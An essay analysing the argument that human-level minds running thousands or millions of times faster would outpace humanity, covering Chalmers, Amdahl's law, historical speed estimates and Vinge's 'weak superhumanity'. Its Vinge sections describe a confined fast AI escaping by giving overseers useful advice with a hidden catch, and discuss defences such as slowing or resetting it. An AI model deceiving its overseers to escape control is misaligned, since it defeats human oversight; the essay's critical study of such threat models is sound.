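# The argument that human-level minds running at high speed would outpace humanity

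## What the argument says

The speed argument is the claim that a machine mind no cleverer than a capable person, but thinking thousands or millions of times faster, would outpace humanity. People could eventually reach any idea the machine had, but it would get there so much sooner that they would have no time to respond. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) and on copying brains into software developed the argument in the 1980s and 1990s, and it has since become part of debates about whether AI could take power from people.

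Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave a case that makes the idea easy to picture. Imagine yourself locked in your house with a thin data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would, incidentally, set you free. Now put a clock on it. Five years inside the house last about two minutes and forty seconds outside. A master who takes one minute to read your message and type a reply has kept you waiting for nearly two years, so you will get perhaps two replies before the five years are up. Your plan has to come almost entirely from thinking, with hardly any chance to try things out on the masters and see how they respond. (Vinge's name for such a mind was "weak superhumanity", and he regarded it as the lesser kind of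 superintelligence.)

### The premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out arguments about machine intelligence as numbered premises, so that opponents could see which line they had to deny. The speed argument fits the same form:

1. A machine can match a human-level mind, meaning a mind with roughly the abilities of a capable person, whatever its material.
2. The machine can run k times faster than a person, where k, the speed ratio, is large.
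3. Its output per calendar year rises roughly in proportion to k.
4. Other people, firms and governments cannot react in the calendar time that this leaves them.
5. So the fast mind gains a decisive edge, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals together.

Chalmers argues that a human-level machine is possible because the brain is itself a machine, people will eventually be able to copy its workings in software, and the copy will behave much as the original did. Such a copy is called an upload, or emulation. Some philosophers reply that software could never reproduce what a brain does. If they are right, the speed argument fails at its first premise. Others accept that software could reproduce the behaviour but deny that it would understand anything or be conscious. This objection does not affect the speed argument because, as Chalmers points out, a system's effect on the world depends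 on its outputs.

The claim that the machine can run k times faster is about the speed of the whole mind, which can't be inferred just from the speed of single parts such as neurons or transistors. A machine with very fast parts can still think slowly if it has to take a great many steps where a brain takes one.

Whether others can react in time depends on how fast they are. A mind at k = 1,000,000 is a million times faster than unaided humans but only twice as fast as a rival's machine at k = 500,000, so the rival would not seem frozen to it. In that situation, a head start matters more than raw speed. One calendar month at k = 1,000 gives 82 years of thinking, provided nobody else has a comparable machine during that month.

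Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. A mind could produce a great deal of work, faster than anyone could interrupt it, and still control no money or machinery and have no allies.

### Subjective time

Subjective time, as the fast mind counts it, is calendar time multiplied by k. At k = 1,000, a calendar day contains 1,000 subjective days, or 2.7 subjective years. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at k = 1,000,000 a subjective year passes in about 32 seconds.

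| Speed ratio k | One calendar second | One calendar day | One subjective year takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 2.7 years | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 27 years | 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 11.6 days | 2,700 years | 32 seconds |

These conversions measure the amount of thinking done, not how long a period feels. Boredom makes an afternoon seem longer, but it adds no subjective time in this sense.

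The best-known illustrations come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces. An upload at k = 10,000 writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at k = 1,000,000 it gets through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Both figures hold up. A four-hour afternoon at 10,000 is four and a half years, about the length of a doctorate, and eight hours at a million is a little over 900 years. If anything the millennium is too low, because a person works perhaps 2,000 hours a year and a machine need not stop to sleep; counted in working hours, the same day holds about 4,000 years of one person's labour. Bostrom also has the upload watch a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (That one is generous. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, which comes to an hour and a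 quarter.)

The teacup example also shows that a mind fast enough to experience centuries of thinking time would experience centuries of waiting for anything slow in the outside world.

### Speed, number and quality

A machine could outperform a person by being faster, by combining many intellects, or by thinking better. Bostrom calls these speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter of his book, summarises the three types. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is especially good at tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't do at all, though it isn't necessarily faster at anything.

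The speed argument deliberately leaves out the quality of thought. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so that running a mind faster, with no other relevant change, doesn't make it more intelligent. In practice the distinction may blur. Enough speed can substitute for quality on a problem if an ordinary mathematician with a thousand years to spare would eventually find what a genius sees in a week, but not if no amount of ordinary thought would solve it.

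Number is harder to distinguish from speed, because many minds and one fast mind can do the same total hours of thinking. One mind at k = 1,000,000 does as many hours of thinking in a year as a million people who think around the clock. A million people can divide up a huge archive, one box of documents each, and finish reading it a million times sooner than one person would. But they can't divide up a long proof in which every step uses the result of the step before. Extra people are of little use for such serial thought, whereas a faster mind shortens it by the full factor k. A fast mind can also read the boxes one after another, so speed can substitute for number, but the reverse isn't always true. A machine that is easy to copy could have both, and many scenarios combine them. Still, an argument that relies on a million copies has different weak points from one that relies on a single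 fast thinker.

### Three conclusions drawn from speed

People have used fast minds to argue for at least three things, and the premises do unequal work in each.

Vinge concludes that the prisoner in his house example would escape. The prisoner would need to do little physically, only write a message that persuades or tricks the masters into setting the prisoner free. This conclusion depends on years of solitary thought being able to substitute for experience of the people to be persuaded.

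The claim that a fast mind would speed up technical progress is stronger than the claim that it could quickly talk its way out of confinement. It requires the mind's output of working devices, medicines or weapons per calendar year to rise with the speedup factor k, even though somebody must still build and test its designs. Talking its way out in three minutes would not show how soon it could have a factory running.

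If fast minds design faster computers and then run on them, they design the next computers sooner, and so on. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. He distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one, and notes that either could in principle happen without the other. He also mentions a "population explosion", a rapid growth in the number of machines doing AI research. A speed explosion requires the same assumptions as faster technical progress, and also that each new generation of hardware remains about as easy to design as the last.

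### The gain on a whole project

How much faster does a project go if only the thinking speeds up? Suppose a project originally takes a time T. A share p of that time goes on thinking. The remaining share, 1 − p, is external waiting: time spent waiting for experiments, construction, computer runs or other people. A mind at speed ratio k cuts the thinking from pT to pT/k and leaves the waiting at (1 − p)T. Divide the old duration by the new one and T cancels:

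gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

A ten-year project with nine years of thinking and one year of waiting has a thinking share, p, of 90%. If thinking runs a million times faster (k = 1,000,000), the nine years shrink to under five minutes. The whole project then takes just over a year, so it finishes about 10 times faster. The gain would be about 2 with p = 50% and about 100 with p = 99%.

These gains are far smaller than the millionfold speedup. At p = 99%, a mind at k = 1,000 already has a gain of 91, and making it a thousand times faster again raises that only to 100. As k grows, the gain approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it. For a millionfold speedup to produce a gain of even 500,000, waiting could make up no more than about a millionth of the original project, or roughly five minutes of a ten-year effort.

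This form of reasoning comes from the computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967), who was writing about parallel processors. Data housekeeping made up about 40% of the instructions that computers of his day executed, and it apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl thought that a dedicated system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, so housekeeping alone would limit a parallel machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors it had. His paper contains no equations; others put the point into algebra later. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang 2026) gives the standard version, with N processors in place of the k in the formula above, and the ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

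Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much, which in effect favors speed over number. The speed argument addresses this limit because a faster mind also does sequential work faster. Suppose 60% of a project is serial thought, 30% is thought that divides cleanly among many people, and 10% is external waiting. A thousand people would finish it about 1.4 times as fast as one person, while a single mind at k = 1,000 would finish it 9.9 times as fast. Faster thought doesn't shorten the waiting, which limits any further gain.

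In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. Cognitive tasks had taken 73% of the time, on average. If we take that share as p, the formula gives a gain of at most 3.7, however large the speed ratio. The paper also works through a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of laboratory work. Speeding up only the cognitive work a hundredfold shortens the project to 12.2 months, a gain of about 3. A millionfold speedup would save roughly another week.

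Eight researchers in one field are a small sample. The 73% figure is also probably too high for p as the formula defines it, because Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks, and much of that time is spent waiting for other people. They cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. A fast mind would wait through nearly all of those weeks unless its reviewers were also fast. So p depends partly on who else has sped up.

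Liang applies the same algebra to people who work with AI agents. Here the time needed for human judgement does not shrink, because a person must still specify what is wanted and check the results. For the machine, this is external waiting. An AI that pursues its own goals would avoid this delay, but Liang does not model such systems. Physical steps such as clinical trials, which Liang treats as a separate bottleneck, would still delay it.

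The formula also treats the project as fixed, which is probably its biggest limitation. A fast mind could choose work that is nearly all thought, such as mathematics, or spend a subjective century looking for a design that needs one experiment instead of the fifty a human team would have run. Better equipment could also shorten the laboratory work. When Hebenstreit and colleagues add robots that do most of the physical work 25 times faster, their three-year project falls to 3.6 months. Biological processes that they assume nobody can speed up take three of those months.

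The claim that output rises in proportion to k therefore rests on two assumptions. The first, built into the term p/k, is that a thousand subjective years of thought are worth a thousand years of a person's thinking, with no allowance for getting stuck, going stale or running out of things to learn without new evidence. The second is that external waiting takes up so little of the work that faster thought can shorten nearly all of it.

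## Where the factor of a million came from

The factor of a million originally came from comparing neurons with transistors. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to respond and a transistor about a billionth, so the transistor is about a million times faster. Writers since 1950 have made very different guesses about how much of this speed advantage carries over to k, the speed ratio of a whole mind.

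### Pulses and nerve cells

Alan Turing (1950) made an early version of the comparison while discussing how to build a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. The parts of computers that corresponded to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells at the time. Turing called this lead a "margin of safety" that could cover losses of speed arising in many ways, and didn't conclude that a machine would think a thousand times faster than a person. He thought machines probably didn't need to be any faster for this task.

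The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that electronic components were about 5,000 times faster than neurons. *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) summarises his figures as five thousandths of a second for a neuron and a millionth of a second for an electronic component. But the brain had some ten billion neurons, while the machines of his day had about ten thousand components. With a million times as many parts, each 5,000 times slower, the brain could carry out about 200 times as many operations per second. Von Neumann concluded that brains solved problems faster than computers because so many of their parts worked at once.

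The factor of a million appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1962 and 1963. Good expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, giving them a pulse-rate advantage of "say a million" over the brain. This implies about a thousand pulses per second for a neuron. He thought even that advantage would probably not make up for the brain's parallel working, because by his count the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other). The machine would therefore have to be "ultraparallel" too, though he wasn't certain of this, because a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations than a brain. Good gave no speed ratio for a mind, and he described his machine by the quality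 of its intellect, which would far surpass that of every human.

### From parts to minds

The engineer Eric Drexler derived a factor of a million in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He warned that comparing existing computers directly with brains was almost useless, since a brain does a huge number of things slowly and at once, while most computers did one thing at a time very fast. He therefore imagined hardware that copied the brain's structure as well as its function. Experimental electronic switches responded a hundred million times faster than synapses, which take thousandths of a second. Electronic signals travel a million times faster than nerve signals, which move at under 100 metres per second. Drexler used the lower figure, because a switch can't respond until a signal reaches it, and concluded that brainlike devices would work "about a million times faster" than brains.

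The calculation can be reconstructed by treating one step of brain activity as a synapse responding (1 millisecond) and a signal travelling 10 centimetres at 100 metres per second (another millisecond). In an electronic copy of the same size, the switch takes 0.01 nanoseconds and the signal takes 1 nanosecond. The copy is therefore about two million times faster (2 milliseconds divided by 1.01 nanoseconds), and nearly all of its delay comes from signal travel. Drexler thought the copy would fit into less than a cubic centimetre. If the signal travels only 1 centimetre, the step takes 0.11 nanoseconds and the ratio rises to about 18 million, which agrees with his second figure of "over ten million".

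Drexler called the estimate crude. A synapse is more complicated than a switch because it changes its own structure as the brain learns. To match this, he gave every switch its own microscopic computer and machinery to rebuild the switch. The whole design relied on a form of atom-by-atom manufacturing that nobody had then or has now.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, started from similar component speeds but gave a much lower figure for the mind. In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), he writes that neurons switch less than a thousand times per second and computer components billions of times, a gap of more than a million. Yet in his description of a newly uploaded person, turning the "speed" control from slow to fast makes that person think only a thousand times faster. He doesn't derive the thousand. He does use a factor of a million later in the article,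 for a visitor to a neutron star whose mind runs on the local matter, but he bases it on nuclear reactions being about a million times faster than chemical ones.

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky derived the factor most directly. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), he observed that events in computer chips already happened "millions of times faster" than events in brain cells, and concluded that people could design minds that think a million times faster than ours. Half a minute would seem to them like one of our years, and an hour like a lifetime. The conversions are correct, but Minsky reached his conclusion without considering how many chip events it takes to do the work of one event in a brain cell. He had reason to expect a large number, because in the same article he describes thinking as the joint product of hundreds of specialised brain regions, with several processes running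 side by side and others supervising them.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil treated the comparison as familiar in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote that the brain's basic transactions are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. He also divided the speed of light, 300 million metres per second, by the speed of nerve signals, 100 metres per second, which gives three million to one. His first example of faster minds is a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom a year is like a millennium. Later, when scientists are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, an hour brings a century of progress. But an hour at k = 1,000,000 is already equivalent to 114 years, so speed accounts for the whole century without the extra intelligence.

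| Source | Parts compared | Ratio between parts | Speed ratio for a mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | Nerve cells and machine parts | 1,000 | None |
| Good | Pulse rates | 1 million | None |
| Drexler | Switching; signal travel | 100 million; 1 million | 1 million; over 10 million if compact |
| Moravec | Switching rates | Over 1 million | 1,000 |
| Minsky | Events in chips and brain cells | "Millions" | 1 million |
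| *The Six Epochs* | Basic transactions; signal travel | Several million; 3 million | 1,000, later 1 million |

Estimates of the speed ratio between electronic and biological parts have been fairly stable, at least since transistors replaced the slower components of the 1950s. The figures for minds differ by a factor of ten thousand, and only Drexler's comes with much of a derivation.

### Why a fast part doesn't make a fast mind

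Let R be the ratio between component speeds. Suppose that one neural event takes d machine steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Suppose also that the machine has too little hardware to give every synapse its own part, so each part has to stand in for m of them, one after another. Then, roughly,

k = R / (d × m)

Minsky's inference works if d and m are both close to 1.

The size of d depends on the wiring as well as on the neuron. According to an article in Nautilus, a mammalian neuron collects inputs from about 1,000 other neurons on average, whereas a transistor has three connections in all. Adding up 1,000 inputs takes 999 additions. A machine with a single adder does them in sequence, so d is 999 additions. With 500 adders it can add the inputs in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and finish after ten rounds. The amount of work is the same in both machines, but the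 second gets through it about a hundred times sooner. (Each addition is itself a short chain of transistor switchings, so d counted in switchings is higher in both cases.)

A slide from a University of Washington course, *Where do we start?*, gives round numbers for estimating m. It lists a clock step of 100 picoseconds for silicon and 100 microseconds for biology, which makes silicon a million times faster. But it also lists 10<sup>15</sup> synapses in the brain and 10<sup>9</sup> transistors on a chip, so if a single chip had to imitate the whole brain, each transistor would have to cover a million synapses in turn. The two factors cancel, and k is 1 even if d is 1. The slide has "An even match???" followed by "Or the wrong comparison???" The second suspicion seems right to me, because chips now hold at least a hundred times as many transistors and a builder can use thousands of chips.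 Drexler's design reduces m to 1 by using one tiny computer per synapse.

Moravec also estimated the brain's computing power from the retina rather than from neuron speed. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each carrying some ten results per second, and a computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. That makes a billion instructions per second, about the power of a Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. Multiplying by 10,000 to scale up from the retina to the whole brain gives ten trillion instructions per second. On these figures, a Cray 2 running a human mind would think 10,000 times slower than a person, and a desk computer of 1989 about a million times slower, although the parts of both were far faster than neurons. Moravec also found that computing power per dollar grew a thousandfold every twenty years. If all of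 that growth could go into speed, then twenty years after a machine matched a person's speed, the same money would buy one at k = 1,000.

Drexler's ratio of ten million also depends on packing all the circuits into a cubic centimetre. If the same circuits were spread through a building 100 metres across, a signal at his electronic speed would take a microsecond to cross it. A nerve signal takes a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain, so thoughts that involve the whole machine would be only about 1,000 times faster than in a brain.

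Tightly packed circuits are hard to cool. If each operation uses the same energy, a mind that runs a million times faster gives off a million times more heat. Drexler gave the example of a machine the size of a coffee mug that draws 15 megawatts and is cooled by three tons of water a minute. He accepted that cooling might limit such machines to lower average speeds. He also passed on a remark by the AI researcher John McCarthy that a building could house the equivalent of ten thousand minds, and added that a large power plant could run each at ten thousand times human speed. At 15 watts per human-speed mind, that takes 1.5 gigawatts. With a fixed power supply, running minds faster means running fewer of them, so the same plant could run only a hundred minds at a million times human speed.

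Memory also causes delay. A transistor may be ready for its next step within a nanosecond, but fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes around a hundred nanoseconds, so a program that fetches something at every step can run only as fast as the memory supplies it. Good saw a related difficulty in 1965. He thought a machine could already store the ten million statements that a person might learn in a lifetime, but would probably need to be ultraparallel to find the right one easily.

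### The 10,000-times estimate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in 2025 with an explicit allowance for d. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they start from transistors that switch billions of times per second and neurons that fire at most about a hundred times per second. At one billion switches per second, R is ten million. They then suppose that the machine needs 1,000 state changes in series for each neural spike, which would make it 10,000 times faster than a person.

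Yudkowsky and Soares regard the allowance of 1,000 steps as very generous, because biological computation tends to be much more parallel than serial, and parallel work requires more hardware without lengthening the chain of steps. The 1,000 steps cover only passing on a spike, not the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. They know of no consensus on how many transistors that computation would take, but would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further steps in series. Another thousand steps would halve the estimate to 5,000. To bring k down to 1, d would have to be ten million.

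This is a fairly strong argument about what physics permits. A sceptic has to find either a very long chain of unavoidable steps inside a single neural event or some other delay of similar size. But the estimate effectively sets m to 1, assumes enough circuitry for the whole brain to work at once, and leaves out the time needed to send signals across the machine and fetch data from memory. Yudkowsky and Soares say they aren't predicting what a full simulation of a neuron would require. They present the transistor as a lower bound on one aspect of what is physically possible.

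How fast an actual machine would think depends on its design, which transistor speed doesn't determine. Drexler (2006) noted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that computer power had grown 10,000-fold in twenty years, while revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas". Yudkowsky and Soares expect great speed to follow soon after people work out how to make computers do the right computations, and they cite calculators as a precedent. But arithmetic is a favourable case. Moravec writes in his essay *The Universal Robot* that average computers are already a million times better than people at arithmetic, while emulating a whole brain would take ten thousand Crays.

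### How fast current AI systems are

Language models, the most widely used AI systems of 2025 and 2026, produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A commercial model ordinarily produces a hundred tokens per second, or 4,500 words a minute. That is about 30 times as fast as a person speaks (150 words a minute) and about 110 times as fast as a person types (40 words a minute). Specialised hardware has run some models more than ten times faster, which is more than 300 times as fast as speech.

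The chips behind such a model run at more than a billion clock steps per second, so at least ten million steps pass for every token. The chips spend much of that time reading from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored in one byte each, and runs on a chip that can read 3.5 trillion bytes per second. The chip has to read all the parameters once to produce a token, which takes a fiftieth of a second, so it can't write more than 50 tokens per second for one user by this method, however fast its transistors are. Engineers can raise the limit by splitting the model across several chips or by designing it to use only some of its parameters for each token. But it is often cheaper to serve many users with each pass through the parameters, which lets the operator run more conversations without making any of them faster.

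How fast a person or model produces text is a poor measure of how fast they think. People do much of their thinking without words, and someone who speaks 150 words a minute may spend a day on 500 words of a difficult argument. A model at 100 tokens per second would be thousands of times faster than that person, but only if its 500 words were as good. Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer. A model that needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning to reach a conclusion takes 200 seconds at the same rate, which is 1.5 times as fast as a person who reaches it in five minutes.

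Timing a person and an AI system on the same task, to the same standard, gives a better estimate of the speed ratio. Suppose a programming job takes a person eight hours and an AI system 20 minutes, so the system finishes 24 times faster. If each spent 12 of those minutes waiting for test programs to run, the person spent 468 minutes thinking and the system spent 8, a speed ratio of about 58. The ratio varies by task, since the same system may be hundreds of times faster than a person at summarising a long document but no faster at a problem on which it keeps making mistakes.

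## Vinge's "weak superhumanity" (1993)

In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called a human-level mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity". The paper is about the Singularity, his word for the point at which technology creates minds greater than human and people's existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge discusses the fast mind when he asks whether people could prevent the Singularity, or at least control its products.

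Vinge doubts that a ban would work, because every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He then considers Drexler, who agreed that superhuman machines were coming but thought people could restrain them with rules or physical confinement, then examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replies that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He argues that physical confinement would also fail, using the example of the prisoner in the locked house, whose masters think a million times more slowly than the prisoner does.

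### The prisoner and the masters

The masters keep a data link open because they want the prisoner's advice, and they act on any advice they judge safe. To escape, the prisoner needs a proposal that is useful enough for the masters to carry out and that also sets the prisoner free in a way they don't notice. Vinge gives no example, but it might be a plan for repairing the masters' telephone network that works as promised and also gives the prisoner an outside line. The prisoner has had a million times as long to hide the catch as the masters are willing to spend looking for it.

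A master who replies in five seconds, barely enough time to read a line and type "yes", gives the prisoner about 58 subjective days to prepare the next message. A committee that studies a proposal for a month may well find the catch, but the prisoner meanwhile has 82,000 subjective years to work on the next one.

The thin link also limits what the prisoner can learn. A good modem of 1993 carried 14,400 bits per second, so a book of half a million characters would take about four and a half minutes to arrive, or nearly nine years by the prisoner's clock. Even if the line were in constant use, the escape plan would have to rest almost entirely on what the prisoner knew at the start. Vinge asks readers to imagine themselves in the house, which gives the prisoner an adult's knowledge of how people think and what they fall for. A machine would have only as much of this knowledge as its makers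 had put in or let it learn.

The masters control the hardware, so they could also run the machine at human speed, stop it between messages, or restore it from a saved copy after each answer so that it could not develop a plan over several exchanges. Vinge discusses none of these defences, but his reply to the rules would apply to them too, because a machine that is slowed or repeatedly reset does less work than a competitor's machine that runs freely. His claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" therefore depends at least as much on competition among the masters as on the machine's speed.

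Vinge published a slightly changed version of the paper as *Technological Singularity* (1993) in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. It replaces "helpful advice" with "a way to escape". The original wording is more informative because it implies that the masters would free the confined mind themselves by following its advice.

### Burning out

Right after naming this kind of mind, Vinge writes that it "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time". At a speedup of k = 1,000,000, three weeks outside would be about 57,500 subjective years, more than ten times as long as writing has existed.

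He doesn't explain the burn-out at that point, but he may have had in mind his later remark about immortality. He writes that a mind that stays at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. The two remarks are not quite consistent. At a million times human speed, three thousand years pass in about 26 hours, so the prisoner would reach that state by the second day, not after a few weeks. Both figures are untested guesses.

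Burn-out hardly affects the escape, which takes only minutes of the masters' time. It matters more for the claim that a fast mind would pull far ahead in technology, because the limit is in subjective time and a faster mind reaches it in less calendar time. If a mind lasts for 3,000 subjective years, it can work for three calendar years at k = 1,000 but only about a day at k = 1,000,000. Its owners could then start a fresh copy, which would have to learn what it needed from the old one's notes before it could carry on.

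### What Vinge thought speed leaves out

In the original paper, Vinge names "weak superhumanity", describes the burn-out and contrasts the idea with something stronger, all in one long parenthesis. "Strong superhumanity", he writes, would be more than "cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". He found it hard to say exactly what it would be, but thought the difference profound. Most speculation about superintelligence ("many" speculations, in the magazine version) seemed to him based on the weak model, and he thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong one.

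Near the end of the paper, Vinge writes that strongly superhuman minds could communicate at widely varying rates, some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. In a 1996 essay attached to his replies in a later debate, he imagined a worldwide network with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. Very large minds would form in it to work on extremely complex problems, then break up into smaller ones, perhaps of human size, for other tasks. He compared this to business corporations, which merge and split, and to bacteria, which pass genes to one another across what people call species.

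The prisoner in the house is close to the opposite of this. He is a single mind with fixed boundaries and a low-bandwidth connection to everyone else. A higher clock speed changes none of that, and it effectively slows the connection because fewer bits arrive per subjective second.

Speed does have a part in Vinge's main argument for rapid change. Animals, he writes, often adapt no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines would run such simulations much faster still, and he expected the result to differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. But humans outpaced natural selection because they gained a new ability, trying things out in imagination, and not because they ran an animal's brain at a higher speed. Read this way, the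 analogy agrees with his view that speed alone is the lesser kind of superintelligence.

Vinge applied the distinction to uploads in a September 1998 email discussion, preserved as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He liked uploading because it gets around most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible. But he thought its most conservative form, which only raises the clock rate, would give only weak superhumanity. The uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", and even if they were immortal, they would stay within the limits of the original blueprint. He added that "to the outside world, a form of superhumanity would exist".

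Suppose an uploaded engineer running at k = 1,000 spends a subjective week on a design. She makes the usual wrong turns and has no better ideas than she would have had before. The customer gets the design ten minutes after asking for it. If the customer is a rival or a jailer, that speed matters more than how the week felt to her.

Still, Vinge did not mainly expect sped-up uploads. In the same message he ranked four possible futures by likelihood, and uploads were not among them. He thought the most likely was a very sudden transition through networks of many small computers. The second most likely was that there would be no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software.

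### Software after hardware

A remark about timing in Vinge's 1993 paper helps the speed argument more than he seems to have intended. He thought it much more likely than not that writing the software would be tricky and involve many false starts, in which case self-aware machines would not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. He also raised the possibility, which he considered far-fetched, of building a human-equivalent mind on hardware weaker than a brain, if people would accept one that was "literally slow".

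Vinge doesn't say what this implies for speed, but it can be worked out. Suppose computers that can run a human-level program at human speed go on sale before the program exists. The hardware will keep improving until the program is ready. At the rate Moravec found, a thousandfold gain in computing power per dollar every twenty years, a program that is ten years late could start at about k = 32, and one that is forty years late could start at k = 1,000,000. If the program were ready on time, the first machine mind would run at k = 1, and people could get used to it as later models sped up. With a long delay, they would have no slow machine to learn from first.

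This works only if the extra power can go into speed. Some of it might be usable only for running more copies, because serial thought and memory delay limit any computer. The programmers might also need the extra power to make the program work at all. People rushing to build a human-level mind will probably try large and wasteful designs, and the first success may use all their computing power, in which case it would start slow however powerful the hardware.

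It was also unclear in 1993 when hardware would match the brain. Vinge reports that at a workshop the year before, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most participants expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, in which case the computers of the day could have been short by a factor of ten billion.

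Vinge later took the software problem more seriously. In notes he wrote in 2003 for a reprint, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) says the strongest argument against a Singularity is that people might have ample hardware but never manage to organise it into a superhuman mind. He expressed this as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware went from a trillion operations per second to a thousand trillion, the logarithm would rise from 12 to 15, so software could become only a quarter more effective. (The figure depends on the units, and Vinge said in 1998 that he did not mean the law as a true principle.) He repeated it in a talk, Vinge (2005), as one reason the Singularity might not happen.

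The law limits what programs people can write, but a finished program still runs faster on a faster machine. So if the software is very hard but not impossible to write, the delay makes a fast start more likely, provided that hardware keeps improving in the meantime. Vinge thought it might not, because he expected hardware progress to level off too if people could not automate chip design.

### Fast dogs and fast insects

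To show that speed isn't enough for strong superhumanity, Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, and it seems unlikely that the dog would have worked out arithmetic by then. Vinge adds that a dog's mind might do better if it were "cleverly rewired" before being sped up. On this view, running a mind faster only lets it do sooner what its structure already allows.

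The example became popular. By 1998 a draft of the Transhumanist *FAQ*, a set of answers about using technology to go beyond human limits, used the sped-up dog to explain the difference between "weak" and "strong" superintelligence, though it said the distinction might not be clear-cut. Max More used the dog more sceptically that year, to express doubt that fast human-level minds would soon produce anything better than themselves.

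In *Genius dogs*, an email to a discussion list, Bostrom (1997) argues that even dogs could carry out the computation that a superintelligent mind performs. He starts from the fact that a person with enough paper, time and patience can carry out any computation by hand, and argues that dogs could do the same. A trainer would teach twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, so that each could carry out the basic steps of a computer. The trainer would then upload the poodles and run them fast, with the program written out on a virtual tape. The answer at each step would be whatever most of the dogs chose, so it wouldn't matter if one got bored, and a dog that disagreed with the majority would get a virtual electric shock. Together the dogs would run a program for general intelligence, or a simulation of a human genius.

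Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the same day, in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997), that in that case the program is superintelligent and the dogs are not. It makes no difference whether a human, a dog or a computer carries out the steps. This seems right, and it also applies to a person who follows the instructions with pencil and paper.

The poodles would also be extremely slow. Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion instructions per second. If the dogs carry out one instruction per second at their natural speed, then at k = 1,000,000 they need about 116 days to produce one second of the genius's thought. They would have to run ten trillion times faster than their natural speed to keep up with one ordinary human. So speed can make up for a lack of quality in principle, but doing it this way takes far more speed than anyone in the debate had proposed.

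Alexander Chislenko made a related point in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), his contribution to a debate about Vinge's idea. The economist Robin Hanson organised the debate that year and introduced it in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Chislenko imagined that people could already model the intelligence of a small insect, and that forty years later they had a million times the memory and processing speed. They would get only "a lot of very fast insects". Anything better would need better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or some automatic process would have to evolve. He thought evolution would often be too slow, because each trial takes time, or too risky, as with software for nuclear power plants.

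This is a good objection to predicting the date of machine intelligence from processor speeds. It is weaker against the speed argument, which starts with a program that already works at human level. If Chislenko's builders had started with that program and made the same millionfold gain, they would have had many human-level minds running very fast. Whether those minds would outpace everyone else depends on what a human mind can do with the extra time.

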